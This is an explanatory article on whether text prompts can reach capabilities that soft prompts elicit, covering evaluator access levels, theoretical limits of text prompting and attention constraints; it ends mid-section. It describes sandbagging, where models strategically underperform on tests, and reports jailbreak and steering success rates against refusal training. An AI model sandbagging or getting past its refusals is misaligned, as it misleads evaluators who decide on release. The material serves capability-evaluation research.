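# Whether text-only users can reach capabilities elicited by soft prompts

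## Soft prompts, text prompts and who can send which

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors fed into a language model in place of words. Gradient descent, which is also used to train language models, sets the numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. A text prompt, also called a hard or discrete prompt, consists only of units from the model's fixed vocabulary. Anyone with a chat window can send a text prompt, but most users don't have the access needed to send a soft prompt.

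People who test models for dangerous abilities have started using soft prompts because a soft prompt can bring out behaviour that no known text prompt produces. When that happens, the testers are unsure what someone who can only type could get from the same model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that developers increasingly justify releasing a model by citing tests that show it cannot do something dangerous. If testers underestimate what users can reach, the developer may release a model that users can turn to harm, and if they overestimate it, the developer may withhold or restrict a model over an ability that no user can reach.

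### How text enters a model

A language model computes with numbers, so software first has to convert the user's text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2, 128,256 for its successor Llama 3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model then looks up each number in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token. An embedding in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 consists of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model does all later computation on these vectors.

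A soft prompt skips the lookup. The later layers process any vector of the right length, whether or not it came from the table, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, a widely used program that runs language models. Twenty tokens of text therefore select twenty rows from a table of 128,256, whereas twenty soft-prompt vectors can each be any point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

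Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, called continuous vectors strictly more expressive than text because a text prompt has to match the embeddings of real words. A soft prompt can reproduce any text prompt exactly by using the embeddings of its tokens, but almost no soft prompt can be reproduced exactly in text. A text prompt with the same effect may still exist, because very different inputs can lead a model to the same output.

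### Training a soft prompt

To sort film reviews, a person might type "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" before each one, an example from *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022). To replace that sentence with a soft prompt, an engineer first collects reviews with known answers.

1. Choose a length, say twenty vectors, and fill them with starting values: random numbers, or the embeddings of ordinary tokens.
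2. Insert the vectors in front of an embedded review and run the model on the combined sequence.
3. Compute the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would alter the loss. This set of slopes is the gradient. Move the twenty vectors a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave every weight of the model alone.
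5. Repeat with more reviews until performance on a separate set of reviews stops improving.

In symbols, let $D$ be the set of training pairs, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the input, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P$ the soft prompt, a grid of $p$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. Training looks for

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathbb{R}^{p\times d}}\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(y \mid [P;E(x)]\big)$$

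where $[P;E(x)]$ means the soft prompt followed by the embedded input. Only $P$ varies. The search for the best text prompt has the same formula with one added condition, that every row of $P$ must be a row of the embedding table. The condition makes the search much harder, because there is no small step from one token to the next for a gradient to recommend. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to cheap ways of adapting models, accordingly presents soft prompts as a way to turn a discrete search for the best text prompt into a continuous one.

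A soft prompt can be effective with only a few vectors. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used 100 vectors by default and trained them for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step. Using more than 20 vectors brought only marginal gains, and their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well with just one. In a small experiment, Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, trained soft prompts to make a 410-million-parameter model repeat a one-token string forever. The loss was 19.8 without a soft prompt, 0.158 with one vector and 0.0003 with four.

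### How much a vector can specify

The space of possible soft prompts is much larger than the space of text prompts of the same length. One token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries at most $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits, so twenty tokens, or about 80 characters of English, carry at most about 340 bits. A soft-prompt vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, so twenty vectors can hold about 1.3 million bits, roughly 3,900 times as many as twenty text tokens.

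The nominal figure overstates what a model can use. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the usable part by training one vector per passage so that the frozen model would reproduce the passage from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, a single vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. Part of this comes from the model's ability to predict English, so the team also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words, which is roughly 7% of the nominal capacity and fourteen times what twenty tokens of text can carry.

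Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the measurement but required perfect reproduction. The errors allowed by the 99% threshold had tended to fall on the first two tokens, and a wrong start leads the model to continue wrongly. Under the stricter rule, the same model still averaged about 1,440 tokens and 4,400 bits. But they also placed the trained vectors in front of ordinary test questions. Multiple-choice accuracy fell moderately and performance on questions that required a written answer collapsed almost entirely, which suggests that a vector can hold a lot of text without being useful for anything else.

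So the bit count is weak evidence about behaviour. It measures how finely a sender can specify an input, but many inputs have the same effect. Tarasov and colleagues found vectors for one passage that worked equally well but were far apart and almost at right angles. A text-only user can also send more than twenty tokens. About 290 arbitrary tokens can carry 4,900 bits, and current services accept far longer messages. Given the bit counts, it is unsurprising that a soft prompt beats a text prompt of the same length, but they are little evidence about how it compares with a longer one.

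### From cheap adaptation to evaluation

Soft prompts began as a way to save money when adapting a model to a task. Around 2020 the usual method was to retrain all the model's weights, which left the owner with a full copy of the model for every task. In January 2021 Li and Liang proposed training only a short prefix of "virtual tokens", amounting to 0.1% of the model's parameters, and matched full retraining at turning data tables into prose. Their prefix acts on every layer of the network. Three months later Lester and colleagues simplified the method by adding vectors only at the input layer. With such a prompt, an 11-billion-parameter model matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests. Some writers, including Xiao and Zhu in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), use "soft prompt" for both designs and for other methods too. The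 input-layer version is the one relevant to text-only users, because typed tokens also enter the model at that layer.

That 2021 work includes an early example of the difficulty evaluators now face. A version of Google's T5 model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, a model more than 220 times larger, which used only text prompts. The team also tried GPT-3's text prompts on its own T5 models, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. The T5 models therefore looked far weaker with text prompts than with soft prompts. But those text prompts were written for GPT-3, so the low scores may reflect poor prompts as much as any limit of text prompting.

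Evaluators took up soft prompts for elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. A low test score can come from a missing ability, but also from an unsuitable prompt, a refusal, or sandbagging (strategic underperformance on a test). In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) induced sandbagging by giving models the same exam questions under two instructions, one to answer correctly and one that rewarded wrong answers. Scores fell under the second instruction, even though the weights hadn't changed. Switching off a small set of the model's internal components then recovered part of the lost performance.

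Niyigaba and colleagues divide elicitation methods into those that change only the model's input and those that change its weights. Soft prompts belong to the first group, but users can't type them as text. Whether elicitation succeeds depends a good deal on the method. In an earlier benchmark, steering a model's internal activations failed to bring out hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that a different form of steering works as well as retraining when a model hides an ability behind a password.

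Nordby applies the same reasoning to prompts. A model may have an ability even if someone tries many prompts without eliciting it. The person learns little from each failure, whereas the gradient shows how to improve every number in a soft prompt at every training step. Twenty vectors of Llama 3's width contain 81,920 such numbers. Nordby also prefers soft prompts to methods that alter the model's inner workings, because those methods may add abilities the original model lacked, and proposes the number of vectors needed as a measure of how far away an ability is. A failed soft prompt does not prove that an ability is absent either, because training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, and most of Nordby's runs stopped before converging for lack of computing power.

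### Who can send what

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as input embeddings and the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access adds gradients and the ability to change internal states. Training a soft prompt requires gradients, so it needs white-box access.

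Text-only access is the lowest level on this scale, and it is less than many black-box evaluators get. A developer may give such evaluators a version of the model without refusal training, or turn off the filters that screen prompts and replies. An ordinary user gets the finished product, with the refusal training and filters in place. A service that also accepts images, vectors or retraining jobs gives its users more than text-only access.

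| Action | Text-only user | Holder of public weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text and read replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send vectors in place of tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read gradients and train a soft prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the weights | No | Yes, in their own copy | Yes |
| Inspect training data and earlier versions of the model | No | Only if the developer publishes them | Yes |
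| Filter or log what other users send | No | Only on a service they run | Yes, on its own service |

Public weights are model parameters that anyone can download and run. People who have them need no special skill to use soft prompts as well as text prompts, because the free software library described in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* trains soft prompts. Anyone running a model with vLLM can set one option to let it accept vectors over a network, but vLLM's documentation advises doing this only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program.

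Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and anything more is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through a controlled connection while keeping the weights on its own servers. An evaluator could then train a soft prompt on a model that the public can access only through text.

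### The evaluator's problem

Suppose a developer plans to offer a new model through a chat website. Its evaluators train a soft prompt of twenty vectors, and with it the model completes 70 of 100 tasks in a test of some hazardous skill. They also spend two weeks writing a few hundred text prompts, and with the best one the model completes 10.

Visitors to the website can't send the twenty vectors, so the score of 70 may greatly overstate what they can do. But there are about $10^{102}$ different strings of twenty Llama 3 tokens, and even more longer ones, which is far too many to cover by sampling. One of the untried strings might also score 70, in which case 10 is far too low. The soft prompt may also have supplied some of the skill itself, since it was trained on worked examples of the task. The developer still needs an estimate of what users can do with text in order to decide whether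 to open the website.

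## What it means for a behaviour to be reachable by text

Evaluators need to know whether text-only users can elicit the same capability as a soft prompt. This question has three versions. The first is whether any text puts the model into the same internal state as the soft prompt. The second is whether any text leads the model to perform about as well, regardless of its internal state. The third is whether someone with limited time, money and access could find such a text. Answering one version can leave the others largely unresolved.

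### Three definitions

As before, $P$ is a soft prompt, $x$ a test question, $E$ the embedding lookup and $\theta$ the model's weights. Let $u$ be a text prompt and $\mathcal{V}^{\le k}$ the set of all text prompts of at most $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the maximum prompt length a service accepts. Let $r_\theta(\cdot)$ be the vector that the model computes at a chosen layer for the last position of its input. Researchers call such vectors activations or internal states.

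A *state match* exists if

$$\exists\, u\in\mathcal{V}^{\le k}:\quad r_\theta([E(u);E(x)])=r_\theta([P;E(x)])\quad\text{for every } x.$$

If a text prompt and a soft prompt produce the same final-layer state, each possible next token has exactly the same probability under both. To guarantee the same whole reply, the states would also have to match at every later position.

For a *behaviour match*, let $s(\cdot)$ be the model's average score on the task with a given prompt, and let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that the evaluator is willing to ignore. A behaviour match exists if

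$$\exists\, u\in\mathcal{V}^{\le k}:\quad s(u)\ \ge\ s(P)-\varepsilon.$$

If the soft prompt scores 70 and the tolerance is 5, any text prompt that scores 65 or more counts as reaching the behaviour. A stricter test would compare the probability of every possible reply under the two prompts. Comparing scores is usually enough when testing for a hazardous skill, because a user who gets a working answer doesn't need a particular wording.

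A behaviour match is *findable* within a search budget $B$ if a search procedure $A$ that spends at most $B$ succeeds often enough:

$$\Pr\big[\,s(A_B)\ \ge\ s(P)-\varepsilon\,\big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Here $A_B$ is the text prompt that the search returns, and $\delta$ is the lowest chance of success that concerns the evaluator. The budget includes queries, computing power, data and access to the model. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) has a similar definition with a probability threshold and a time limit, which it suggests could be a prompt engineer's working day. Someone other than the user can run the search. For example, someone with a copy of the weights can search with gradients and post the resulting text online, so that a text-only user only has to paste it.

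The definitions above require one prompt that works across all test questions, as a soft prompt does. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) set a weaker requirement in *What's the Magic Word?*, where an output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt leads the model to produce it. The prompt may be different for every starting text. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if prompts of at most $k$ tokens reach the desired output in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of cases. Their $\epsilon$ is a share of failures, whereas the $\varepsilon$ above is a loss of score. The weaker requirement is relevant to risk because a real user can also write a new prompt for each question, but finding a prompt fitted to one question may require already knowing the answer.

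### Text prompts and the states they produce

A text prompt is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all possible text prompts is countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives the model one state at a given position and layer. The space of conceivable states is continuous and has thousands of dimensions, so a countable set of points leaves almost all of it empty. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the empty places holes.

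Their proofs build on a result from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different text prompts almost surely give different states at the last position. A function with this property is called injective. The argument has three steps.

1. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their states, $h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$, as a function of the weights. If the model uses smooth components, $h$ is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
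2. It is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts differ. So $h$ is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights separate the prompts with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume onto a set without any. Training therefore doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set.

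"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" also searched for collisions, which are different prompts that give the same state. It compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in each model and found none. A distance below one millionth would have counted as a collision, and the smallest final-layer distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, relies on this uniqueness to recover a prompt from its states at every position. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the right state, fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small.

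### Why steered states miss the text states

Mishra and colleagues study activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states while it runs. If $F$ computes the state at position $i$ from the earlier states and the current token $s_i$, steering produces

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i},\, s_i;\,\theta)+\lambda v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. They ask whether any text prompt gives the unsteered model the state $\tilde r_i$. Three theorems answer this for increasingly deliberate choices of $v$.

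Theorem 4.2 shows that if the weights $\theta$ and the vector $v$ are both drawn from distributions with a density, such as a Gaussian, the probability that a steered state equals the state of some text prompt is zero. The proof treats the squared distance between the steered state and a text state as a function of both $\theta$ and $v$. At $v=0$ this function equals $h$ from the injectivity proof, which is not zero everywhere. It is therefore not zero everywhere either, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

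People usually compute a steering vector by averaging the model's states over prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Unlike a random vector, such a vector depends on the weights, so it could in principle be related to the text states in some special way. Theorem 4.4 rules this out. The vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same argument applies if the states differ for at least one setting of the weights, and the paper constructs such a setting for each possible case. The proof assumes that the prompts in the two sets are not all equally long, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat software breaks the second assumption by wrapping every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens. The result may well still hold, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction, but the proof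 doesn't cover this case.

Theorem 4.5 allows an adversary to choose $v$ so that the steered state equals a text state at one position. The two states almost surely differ at the next position, because $v$ had to be exactly the difference between two particular states, and it is almost never also the difference between the next two.

These theorems show that steering almost never lands exactly on a text state, but they put no lower bound on how far away it lands. Similarly, decimals with finitely many digits are countable, so a real number drawn at random is almost surely not one of them, yet such decimals come arbitrarily close to it. With a limited prompt length there are only finitely many text states, so they can't be that dense, but the theorems still don't rule out near matches. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

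The theorems also assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, so their "almost surely" applies to an idealized model. A state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, and there are more Llama 3 prompts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore share a last-position state on a real computer. This doesn't show that text fills the holes, and Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions in tests on models with weights rounded to as few as four bits.

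The inversion experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives some idea of the actual distances. They steered three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B) with each of two vectors, one that reduced refusals and one that gave the model a malicious persona, on ten prompts per vector. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states. On steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary gave a state close to the steered one. When the team instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally.

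The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt's failure there rules out every text prompt that lines up with the steered prompt position by position, even though SipIt tried only one token at a time. It doesn't rule out longer prompts, which put other text before the question. The theorems cover those, but only for exact matches.

### From steering to soft prompts

Steering changes the model's states at every position, including those of the question and the reply. A soft prompt only adds input vectors, and the model computes everything after them in the normal way. Mishra and colleagues state that their claim does not extend to soft prompts. In a small side test, they trained prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors to reproduce steered replies, and none succeeded. A few failed training runs cannot show that no such prefix exists, but they are a reason not to treat steering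 and soft prompts as interchangeable.

Part of the argument does carry over. The analyticity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds for the input embeddings as well as the weights. So fix the weights, a test question $x$ and a text prompt $u$, and let only the soft prompt vary:

$$g_u(P)=\big\|\,r_\theta([P;E(x)])-r_\theta([E(u);E(x)])\,\big\|^2 .$$

The function $g_u$ is real-analytic in $P$. It is not zero everywhere, because $P$ can be the embeddings of any text with the right number of tokens, and two such texts give different states, so they can't both match $u$. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. There are countably many text prompts $u$, so the union of their zero sets also has measure zero. A soft prompt drawn at random therefore almost surely has no exact state match in text.

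For trained soft prompts, the conclusion is an inference, because they are not drawn at random. If training starts from random numbers and its steps preserve volume, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for weights, the trained prompt will almost surely miss the text states too. They did not prove this for soft prompts. The inference is even weaker when training starts from the embeddings of ordinary tokens, as it often does, because the starting point isn't random either.

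Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) conclude in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many building blocks of modern models are surjective, meaning that every output is produced by some input. This does not contradict the seemingly opposite conclusion of Mishra and colleagues, because Jiang and Haghtalab's inputs are continuous vectors, while those of Mishra and colleagues are text.

### The same behaviour from different states

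Different text prompts can produce the same behaviour even though each puts the model in a different state. For example, people often reword a question and get the same answer. So even if no text prompt matches a soft prompt's state, one may still produce the same behaviour.

The last step of the model's computation explains why. The model gives each token $b$ in the vocabulary a score, $w_b\cdot r$, where $r$ is the final state and $w_b$ a vector belonging to that token. Suppose that it always picks the token with the highest score, and that this is token $a$. Another state $r'$ leads to the same choice whenever

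$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot(r-r')\ <\ (w_a-w_b)\cdot r\qquad\text{for every } b\neq a.$$

The right-hand side is the lead that $a$ has over $b$. Any change of state that doesn't erase this lead leaves the choice unchanged, so a whole region of states produces each token. A test that only marks answers right or wrong allows even more variation, because many different replies are correct.

Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour into a text prompt, then measured how far the model's states were from the steered ones. In the Llama model, the distance grew as they added examples, even though the model behaved more like the steered model with 32 or 64 of them. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly, and the behaviour followed a different pattern.

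This test measured behaviour coarsely. It used ten questions and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the standard refusal phrases. Some of the Llama model's published replies at 32 and 64 examples would pass that check even though they stray from the request. The text prompt might have been much further from matching steering if the replies had been scored for usefulness. So whether a behaviour match exists can depend on how the evaluator scores the replies.

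In another test the team asked the Llama model to copy a reply that steering had produced. The model reproduced it word for word, but its states still differed from the steered ones. This behaviour match needs no tolerance, but it is useless as elicitation because the prompt already contained the answer. For the same reason, Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the user writes the desired output in the model's place. Evaluators looking for a behaviour match also have to exclude prompts that contain the answers.

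A figure caption in the steering paper goes further than the theorems, stating that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The paper's own comparison of attacks shows that this can't be true of behaviour in the ordinary sense. On 572 requests that chat models should refuse, a simple attack that the paper classes as black-box succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 98% of the time, and steering succeeded every time. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with special adversarial training, the same attack never succeeded, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. The paper concludes that evaluations should report separately what internal access can do and what prompts can do. That advice holds up, but the 0% result comes from a single attack and doesn't show how well other text could do.

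Short text prompts can often control which token a model predicts next. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Across three models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. But each success involved a single token after a single passage, whereas a soft prompt that completes 70 of 100 tasks has to steer long answers to many questions.

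### What text cannot specify

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the more demanding case in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They fix a model and a task, meaning a list of questions with one required answer each, and ask for a single text prompt that makes those answers likely. They measure this by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the required answer, averaged over the questions. A prompt solves the task at level $\alpha$ if the loss is at most $\alpha$.

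Their simplest limit comes from counting. Take one question, a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and prompts of at most $m$ tokens. There are at most $(T+1)^m$ such prompts. Probabilities add up to one, so under any single prompt at most $e^{\alpha}$ answers can have a probability of $e^{-\alpha}$ or more. But there are $T^L$ possible answers of length $L$. Whenever

$$T^{L}\ >\ e^{\alpha}\,(T+1)^{m},$$

some answer is out of reach of every prompt. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about $10^{102}$ prompts of up to 20 tokens, and each can make at most two answers at least 50% likely. There are about $10^{511}$ strings of 100 tokens, so fewer than one in $10^{408}$ of them is within reach. A soft prompt has more room, since a 100-token string contains at most about 1,700 bits and Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector could convey about 4,900.

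But nearly all of those 100-token strings are gibberish, and the argument doesn't identify any useful answer that text can't reach. It also no longer holds once the prompt can be longer than the answer, as chat services generally allow. It is most relevant when a soft prompt makes a model recite one arbitrary string, because probably no short text prompt has the same effect.

A related theorem shows that a short prompt has less influence as the answer grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model attends to. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average loss per token eventually falls below any chosen level. But the proof doesn't give the answer length needed for a real model, which could be enormous because the proof's bounds grow exponentially with the size of the model's internal vectors.

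Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on 90 competition mathematics problems with four models. A one-line instruction to give a strict step-by-step proof left the models' scores unchanged, at 12, 19, 30 and 59 problems. Hints made by condensing the answers to about a tenth of their length raised the scores to 42, 72, 75 and 84. The hints contained information from the answers, so part of the gain came from that information. The failure of one instruction is also little evidence about whether other short prompts would work.

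### The incompleteness theorem

Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no model can be prompted with text to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the answers. The proof uses only two questions of equal length, $x$ and $z$. The required answer to $x$ is a long string $y$ followed by one token, and the required answer to $z$ is $y$ followed by a different token.

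For any $N$, the counting argument shows that there is a $y$ that no prompt of up to $N$ tokens can produce, so the prompt must be longer than $N$. The short question then sits between a very long prompt and a very long partial answer. Its influence fades, and the model's predictions after $x$ and after $z$ become almost the same. The model therefore can't confidently predict one final token after $x$ and a different one after $z$. In the proof, the two probabilities add up to at most 1.1, so the average loss is at least $-\ln 0.55\approx 0.6$.

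The theorem requires a prompt for every set of answers, including answers of unlimited length that nobody would ask for. The result reverses when answer length is capped. Yu and colleagues show that, for suitable questions, some model can give any set of answers within the cap when given the right text prompt. That model has memorized a table, and each prompt works like an index number into it. The limitation therefore comes from allowing unlimited answers and fixing the model, not from text as such. Yu and colleagues contrast the limitation with proofs that soft prompts can make a model memorize any finite dataset, but note that those proofs use different settings, so the two sets of results don't measure a gap between text and soft prompts on any one model.

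### Whether anyone can find the prompt

A suitable prompt may exist and still be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. This problem is in NP because anyone with the model can run it with a proposed prompt and compute the loss. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. To prove this, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it.

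They use 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. It consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to find values that satisfy all the clauses at once. The translation builds a small artificial language model for each puzzle:

1. Give the model one token for each variable and one for each clause.
2. Let its attention layer measure what fraction of the input each variable's token makes up. A token that appears often enough means "true", and one that is absent means "false".
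3. At each step of the answer, let the model give the next required token a high probability only if the corresponding clause is satisfied.
4. Ask for a prompt that gives the complete answer a probability of at least one half.

A prompt with many A tokens would satisfy the clause above, as would one with no C tokens. Any prompt that gives the whole answer a high probability encodes a solution to the puzzle, and any solution gives such a prompt, apart from two trivial cases that are easy to check separately. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast. This holds even with a single question, and even when the model always picks its most likely token.

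All of this concerns the worst case: unless P equals NP, no method is fast for every combination of model and task. The theorem's hard cases are models built to hide a logic puzzle, and it doesn't show that a commercial model given a chemistry test is one of them. Yu and colleagues add that their result is about the best possible prompt and doesn't extend to the merely good prompts that practical searches find. NP-completeness also no longer suggests that the search takes exponential time in the worst case, because in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

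A guarantee that a prompt exists doesn't show how much effort it would take to find. Jiang and Haghtalab caution that their existence results do not mean that anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computing or information. The evaluators therefore have to search for a prompt themselves. If they find a text prompt that scores 65 on fresh questions without containing the answers, they have shown that a behaviour match exists and that their budget was enough to find it. If two weeks of writing prompts yields nothing above 10, they have learned how one method did with one budget. That result doesn't rule out a better prompt, and it is little evidence of what someone with more queries, or with gradients, could find.

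## Checking whether the soft prompt drew out an ability or taught it

In the chat-website example, the soft prompt's 60-point lead over the best text prompt may come partly from the worked examples it was trained on. The evaluators should settle this before they try to turn the soft prompt into text or search for a better text prompt, because the answer affects which comparison is fair. If the vectors carry information from the training data, the soft prompt's score partly reflects that data, and the evaluators should compare it with the score a user gets by pasting the same examples into the chat window.

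### What a soft prompt can carry

Unlearning methods try to remove particular information from a trained model, and some auditors have used soft prompts to check whether it is gone. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this practice with questions about invented writers. They added vectors after each question and trained them until the model gave one chosen answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never seen the facts, 2.95 if it had trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after each of seven unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically significant, so an auditor couldn't tell from the number of vectors whether the model knew the answer. The team also trained soft prompts to produce random strings of characters, which no model could have learned in advance. One vector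 was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400.

Each of those soft prompts conveyed only one answer, whereas evaluators usually train a single soft prompt on many questions. But the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each contain at most 1,000 bits, well below the roughly 4,900 that Kuratov and colleagues measured for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors, and that sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens of text in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. A soft prompt of twenty vectors is therefore long enough to have memorized its training answers.

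### Why attention limits what a prompt can teach

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), argue that soft prompts can elicit skills a model already has but cannot teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention. In an attention layer, the model computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the input. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $x_j$ the vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ a fixed matrix. The output at position $i$ is

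$$t_i=\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j,\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}=1.$$

Now put one trained vector $s$ in front of the input, and let $a_i$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to it. The weights still have to add up to one, so all the others shrink by the same factor, and the output becomes

$$t'_i=a_iW_Vs+(1-a_i)\,t_i.$$

Suppose a word gave 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 20% to another. If the trained vector takes half of the attention, those shares become 30% and 10%, still a ratio of three to one. The vector can push the layer's output in the fixed direction $W_Vs$, but it cannot make the layer give more attention to the second word than to the first. Retraining can, because it changes the matrices that determine the attention shares.

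Petrov and colleagues tested the argument on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used prefixes that act at every layer and can reproduce the effect of any input-layer soft prompt, so a soft prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't. One model learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, while training a prefix to do the same gave 0%.

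The prefix worked well when the model already had the skill. Another model had practised four tasks (sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two) without being told which to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix of ten vectors produced a new combination, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. On this counting task, the team compared a prefix with a small trainable correction to the weights that had exactly as many adjustable numbers. The correction reached 92% and the prefix 0%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of adjustable numbers.

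The equation covers only one layer. Changing one layer's output changes the next layer's input, which can change that layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is more restricted than retraining, but they don't prove that deep models can't learn new tasks this way, and they leave large models to later work. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in large language models, more so when the prefix was long relative to the input. This is partly compatible with the equation, since a longer prefix takes a larger share of the attention. The prefixes also performed badly, so the changed attention doesn't show that the model had learned the task.

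*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows another limit in a test with simulated coins. Researchers trained a model to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt it to a mixture of only two coins. Soft prompts improved its predictions but could not make them optimal.

### Models that a soft prompt can control completely

Several proofs seem to contradict these limits. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer in which one vector determines the reply to every possible one-token message. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $m(k)$ as the number of the desired reply to token $k$, the vector is

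$$s=\Big(\frac{m(1)}{V},\ \frac{m(2)}{V},\ \ldots,\ \frac{m(V)}{V}\Big).$$

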